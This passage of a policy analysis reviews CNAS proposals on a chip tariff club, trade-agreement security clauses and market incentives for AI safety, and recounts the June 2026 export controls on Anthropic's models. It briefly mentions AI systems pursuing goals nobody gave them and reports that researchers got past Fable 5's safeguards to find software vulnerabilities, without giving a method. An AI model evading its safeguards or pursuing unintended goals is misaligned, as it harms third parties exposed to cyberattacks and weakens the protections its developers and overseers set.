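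The tariff would also require identifying the chips inside each machine. Kilcrease and Gertz admit that this would be technically complex and suggest borrowing from the tracing rules for the federal purchasing ban. But a tariff would cover far more products than the ban, and small importers may not know who made every component. Kilcrease and Gertz do not estimate the total cost to buyers. Gertz's earlier warning about defence contractors applies here too, because a tariff that protects the supply of mature chips would make some military equipment more expensive.

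### Would allies trust Washington?

The proposal asks European governments to raise tariffs on China while many of their exporters are paying American ones. The Brussels think tank EPC expects any effective coalition on Chinese trade practices to need both the EU and the United States. But it points out that Washington kept high tariffs on European metal, even though excess metal production was an obvious subject for cooperation. In a joint statement, the two sides said only that they "intend to consider the possibility to cooperate".

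Chip policy has given allies further reason for caution. In January 2026 the administration told officials to keep negotiating with trading partners, but it also signalled broader tariffs, according to SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association. By September Commerce Secretary Lutnick was planning a wide chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes a similar arrangement with Taiwan, in which future chip duties will favour Taiwanese producers that invest in America. The German factory could sell to American customers tariff-free under the club, but under Lutnick's plan its owner might have to build another factory in the United States to get the same treatment.

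Europe is also trying to build up its own suppliers, including through "Buy Europe" rules for defence. Kilcrease and Gertz hope that access to American government contracts would persuade Europe to open its own contracts in return. As evidence of some European support, they cite a group of think tanks advising the G7 that has recommended purchasing rules to exclude Chinese mature chips. But European governments would give up some freedom to favour local firms in return for access that a later American president might withdraw.

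### Can a trade agreement secure cooperation?

The administration has already tried writing economic security promises into trade deals. In 2025, Malaysia agreed that it "shall" align with American national security tariffs and export controls. *Economic and National Security Provisions in U.S. Trade Agreements* (2025) quotes Gertz, who welcomed the deal but thought this blanket promise impractical. He preferred a process for deciding when Malaysia would align and what it would get in return. By late 2026, in *Getting U.S. Trade Deals To Spur Economic Security Co-Operation*, he doubted binding promises in general.

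The chips club partly addresses that concern, because members would need specific legal powers and could lose tariff-free access. But the April comments specify a penalty only for unreported subsidies. A member could pass the common tariff into law and then let its customs officers ignore Chinese chips inside imported goods.

*Economic Security in Trade Agreements* (2025), a reply to Gertz on a trade law blog, asks two more basic questions: what countries are seeking security against, and whether trade agreements already deal with security appropriately. The first is easy to answer for the club, which concerns one product and one country. On the second, existing agreements usually let a country restrict trade for its own security but don't oblige its partners to do the same, so Chinese chips can go to another market.

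### Working with South Korea and North America

South Korea is an obvious candidate for a chips club because it is a major chip producer and a close ally. In *Invested Allies* (CNAS, May 2026), Gertz and Eleanor Hume recommend working towards binding agreements in strategic industries. They also want Washington to help Korean companies invest in the United States by speeding up permits and ensuring their employees can get visas. Visas matter because a Korean firm can't easily set up an American factory if its engineers can't enter the country.

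North America poses a different problem because companies there already share supply chains. A car assembled in Mexico may enter the United States with Chinese chips inside it. Kilcrease and Gertz argue that a weakness in one country puts the other two at risk, and that common security rules would let the three keep low-risk trade open. They drafted model treaty text for the review of the North American trade agreement. In *The Case for Bringing Economic Security Priorities into U.S. Trade Agreements*, Gertz (2025) offered that text as a template for deals with other partners.

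Even a successful club would rely on China for some of what its factories need. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, China supplies more than 5 per cent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and about 90 per cent of the rare earths they need. The club would therefore also need the separate minerals agreement to succeed.

Governments have so far preferred looser commitments. By early October 2026, the United States and 14 partners had pledged to address excess capacity in key industries, as Law360's *US, 14 Allies Pledge Coordination On EV, Chip Overproduction* reported. Some of those partners were still under investigation for excess capacity. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains under the Pax Silica initiative. It set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions,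 according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

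## Aligning AI companies' incentives with national security

Export controls and trade agreements deal with what crosses a border, so they have little effect on how carefully an American company tests an AI model before selling it to an American bank. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (CNAS, May 2026), Gertz and Kilcrease consider whether customers like the bank might push companies to test carefully by refusing to buy models they don't trust. They conclude that much depends on who the main paying customers turn out to be, and that government policy can make this pressure more likely.

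Gertz and Kilcrease describe their work as a discussion paper. It draws on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and the United Arab Emirates. They spoke to chip companies, AI developers, businesses that use AI, investors, safety experts, economists and officials. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds AI safety research, supported the project. Gertz and Kilcrease map several ways the AI market could develop and what each might mean for security, but they don't claim to prove that any market structure causes better or worse outcomes. Some of their evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. For example, the expectation that businesses will become the most lucrative customers rests partly on interviews with venture investors and AI company employees.

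### Three interests that can conflict

Gertz and Kilcrease consider three national security interests. The first is to spread the benefits of AI while limiting misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The second is to ensure that AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Failures range from a misread instruction to an autonomous system that pursues a goal nobody gave it. The third is to keep the United States' lead over China, partly for military reasons and partly because Beijing could pressure countries that came to depend on Chinese AI.

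If Washington tries only to stay ahead, companies may neglect the risks of misuse and loss of control to build powerful systems as fast as possible. If it pauses American development until those risks are fully resolved, rivals may carry on and the American lead will shrink. Gertz and Kilcrease want to advance all three interests without sacrificing any. That aim is reasonable, but it gives officials little help when making a release safer would delay it.

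### Which customers want safe AI?

AI companies adapt their products to the customers they hope to win. Those that choose the most lucrative customers will have more to spend on research, so their choices will influence the technology as a whole. How much safety a customer demands depends largely on how much of the damage it would bear if something went wrong. Gertz and Kilcrease apply this reasoning to four end markets: enterprises, consumers, governments and the AI companies themselves.

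Enterprises have strong reasons to be careful. A power company could face lawsuits and a ruined reputation if an AI agent cut off a hospital's electricity. So it will want to understand how the model makes decisions, and its IT department will monitor what the model does. If AI developers earn most of their revenue from such customers, they might compete to prove their models are reliable, which Gertz and Kilcrease call a "race to the top".

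But caution can also stop businesses from buying AI. Census Bureau surveys in early 2026 found that only 18 per cent of American businesses used it for any function. Businesses that want to buy AI have trouble comparing products. Developers publish "model cards" that describe a model's abilities and risks, but write them mainly for other developers. Some large insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies.

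Consumers often pay little or nothing, so companies earn money from advertising, small subscriptions or data, and try to keep people using the product. Users may worry that a chatbot will leak their messages but have little reason to think about its role in attacks on others. Gertz and Kilcrease compare this to home internet routers, since a hacked router can endanger a wider network with little effect on its owner. Legal liability could make companies more careful. Section 230, the law that shields websites from responsibility for what their users post, probably does not protect a company whose AI writes the text itself.

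Governments may want safety most of all, because they would have to deal with a catastrophe whoever caused it. They are also becoming large users of AI. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, had 1.7 million active users about six months after its launch, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). But a government can press a company to remove safeguards that limit surveillance or military operations. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already disputing such limits when Gertz and Kilcrease wrote their paper.

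AI companies may keep some models for internal use instead of selling them. Developers already use their models to write code for the next ones, and a company whose model picked stocks well might prefer to use it for its own trading. No outside customer would then ask how safe the model was, and the company might skimp on safeguards because it expected only its own staff to use the model. Gertz and Kilcrease imagine a biotech company that automates its research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. One advantage of keeping a model internal is that fewer people can misuse it.

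### Too few companies or too many

The government's influence over AI also depends on how many companies it has to deal with. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, although its rivals had about a third of the market by the end of 2025. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have historically held about two-thirds of the cloud market. Gertz and Kilcrease name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three leading model developers.

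If one of those developers pulled so far ahead that everyone depended on its model, it could more easily keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and foreign armies, much as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave its Mythos model only to approved users. But officials could hardly threaten to shut down a company that banks, hospitals and the armed forces all relied on. The company could resist rules it disliked, and a single flaw in its product could cause damage in all of them at once.

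If dozens of companies in many countries sold equally good models, no single company could dictate terms to a government, but an American export ban would achieve little because foreign buyers could go elsewhere. Safeguards would also put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safeguards account for 5 to 16 per cent of the computing cost of running leading models. A company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models could save $50 million to $160 million by dropping them.

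They think the most likely outcome is a small group of large competitors. Officials can negotiate voluntary commitments with a small group, and customers can leave a company that abuses its position. But the companies may still race one another, and they may be less independent than they look, because firms at different layers of the AI stack invest in each other. Nvidia, for example, tied its investments in OpenAI to OpenAI's commitments to buy its chips, so trouble at one company could spread to the other.

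### Conditions on American compute

Washington has the most influence at the chip and data-centre layer, because the United States and its allies have a large lead there. Gertz and Kilcrease would keep strict limits on China's access to chips. Chinese firms would then need most of their limited output at home and have little left to export. But if Washington hoarded its own technology, other countries might build on Chinese systems instead, as many did when Huawei sold them 5G networks.

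They would therefore promote American exports, but with conditions. A data-centre company in Jakarta that wanted American chips would have to secure its buildings and networks, check who its customers were, and accept audits of how they used its computing power. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write the conditions. The government would apply the same conditions, as far as possible, through export licences, promotion programmes and agreements with other governments. That would prevent foreign operators from undercutting American data centres by neglecting security.

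Gertz had worked on parts of this plan before. In CNAS's *Response to Request For Comment* (2024), he and his co-authors recommended faster permits for the energy projects that data centres need and security standards proportionate to the risks. They also wanted research into security features built into AI chips, coordination with other countries, and closer attention from competition agencies to the market for advanced compute.

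In CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), Gertz, Janet Egan, Daniel Remler and Ruby Scanlon commented on the American AI Exports Program, under which the Commerce Department supports groups of companies that sell packages of American AI abroad. Alibaba and Huawei already marketed an "AI in a box" as combining chips, cloud services and trained models. Gertz and his coauthors recommended concentrating on "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than American interests warrant. They also wanted security safeguards for the companies taking part, and common technical standards that would let customers switch between American vendors, which might ease customers' fear of dependence.

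The programme that opened in April 2026 matched this advice only in part. According to Mondaq, its selection criteria include end use and cybersecurity, which cover some of the safeguards. But Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* criticised the department for naming no target countries and giving little idea of how it would judge bids. The first project marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, where federal support may change very little because the country is a close ally that already had American suppliers.

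### Making safety worth paying for

A power company may want a safe model but have no way to recognise one. Gertz and Kilcrease would start by giving buyers better information. CAISI and the standards institute would work with industry on common methods for outside evaluations, and the Securities and Exchange Commission would explain when AI risks are serious enough that companies must disclose them to investors. Developers might also have to report the most serious cases of misuse or loss of control to CAISI, confidentially at first, even for models they use only internally.

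Information matters more to a company that may have to pay for harm. The law currently gives little guidance on how to divide liability among the developer of a model, the firm that builds an application on it and the customer that uses it. Legislation would provide the clearest answer. Without it, officials and industry could agree on good testing practices, which courts could use to decide whether a company had been negligent.

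Clearer liability would help insurers set prices. Independent certifiers could vet AI products, and companies that reduced their risks could pay lower premiums. Insurance is probably the least certain part of the plan, because insurers can learn from frequent small failures, such as a chatbot that quotes the wrong prices, but have no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks on power grids. Government purchasing is simpler, since departments could write safety requirements into their own contracts. Private buyers could then copy those requirements.

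### Antitrust and open-weight models

Competing companies may each want more time for testing but fear slowing down alone. If they coordinate, they risk breaking antitrust law. Gertz and Kilcrease want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say how much concentration is acceptable and which kinds of safety cooperation are lawful. Their main example is sharing information about unauthorized "distillation", in which a rival trains its model on another model's output.

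Agency guidance on what the government considers lawful would only partly protect companies, because private customers could still sue. An agreement to slow down would also be harder to defend than an exchange of information about attacks, because slowing down could leave customers with fewer or worse products.

Gertz and Kilcrease also want Washington to compete in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can download and alter them. They cite an analysis estimating that these models have about 30 per cent of the market, at prices about 90 per cent below those of closed equivalents. The leading ones are mostly Chinese, and American companies such as Airbnb have built on them. Gertz and Kilcrease want the government to assess the risks of Chinese models and restrict them where the findings justify it. They also want it to give American researchers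 computing power to develop alternatives and to help export the results.

An American open-weight model might start with better safeguards, but anyone with enough technical skill could remove them, as Gertz and Kilcrease acknowledge. The policy would probably do more to limit Beijing's influence than to prevent misuse.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

Five weeks after the paper appeared, the government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and was available only to a small group of cyber defence partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time,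 so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government imposed the controls after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Lawfare, the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the result a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique involved only routine defensive work. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

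Anthropic also tested other models and found that several could do the same thing, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were right, foreigners could get most of what the order denied them from other models. Gertz and Kilcrease had described this problem for export controls in a fragmented market. Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) adds that a trained model is harder to control than a chip because it is a file that someone can send abroad in seconds.

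The order also undercut export promotion. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argued that it strengthened foreign demand for "sovereign AI", systems a country controls itself. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreign customers to seek alternatives to American technology. Interest in sovereign AI was already growing fast before the order. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, but its data end in June, too early to show much effect from the order.

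Gertz and Kilcrease had proposed conditions that foreign buyers would know in advance, but Fable 5's customers lost access to it without warning three days after its release. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress called the result an emerging system of "de facto licensing". Such a system can force a company to improve its safeguards quickly, as it did here, but it makes planning difficult for companies and their customers.

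### Do business customers protect anyone else?

Anthropic's customer base fits the expectation that businesses would pay well for AI. Investor documents cited by Gertz and Kilcrease show that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses and expects to continue to. This doesn't show that customers chose Anthropic for its safety, since they may have wanted a model that was good at writing code. The documents also project that the company will not become profitable until 2028, which gives it a reason to save computing power, including the computing power used by safeguards.

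Businesses mostly want protection from their own losses, so they want a model that follows instructions and keeps company data private. They gain much less when the same model refuses to help a stranger plan a cyberattack, and they may even lose. Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's new filter would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding. This would inconvenience software companies, while the people the filter protected might be customers of an unrelated hospital or bank. Anthropic added the filter because of government pressure, not customer demand. However, it had already launched Fable 5 with unusually strict safeguards that it knew would frustrate users, so a company may sometimes protect outsiders before anyone forces it to.

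Gertz and Kilcrease expect business demand to bring only "imperfect" benefits for national security, and an example with invented numbers shows why. A bank can pay $100,000 a year for stronger controls on its AI agents. If the controls would save it $300,000 in expected losses, it buys them. If they would save the bank only $20,000 but spare other people $2 million in expected harm, it has no financial reason to buy them. Making the bank liable for 5 per cent of that outside harm would add $100,000 to its expected savings, so the controls would be worth buying.

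This works only for harm the bank's own agents cause. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, the bank has done nothing wrong and a court would have no reason to charge it. To create an incentive to prevent such misuse, the law would have to hold the developer liable, and the developer would probably pass some of the cost on to the bank and its other customers.
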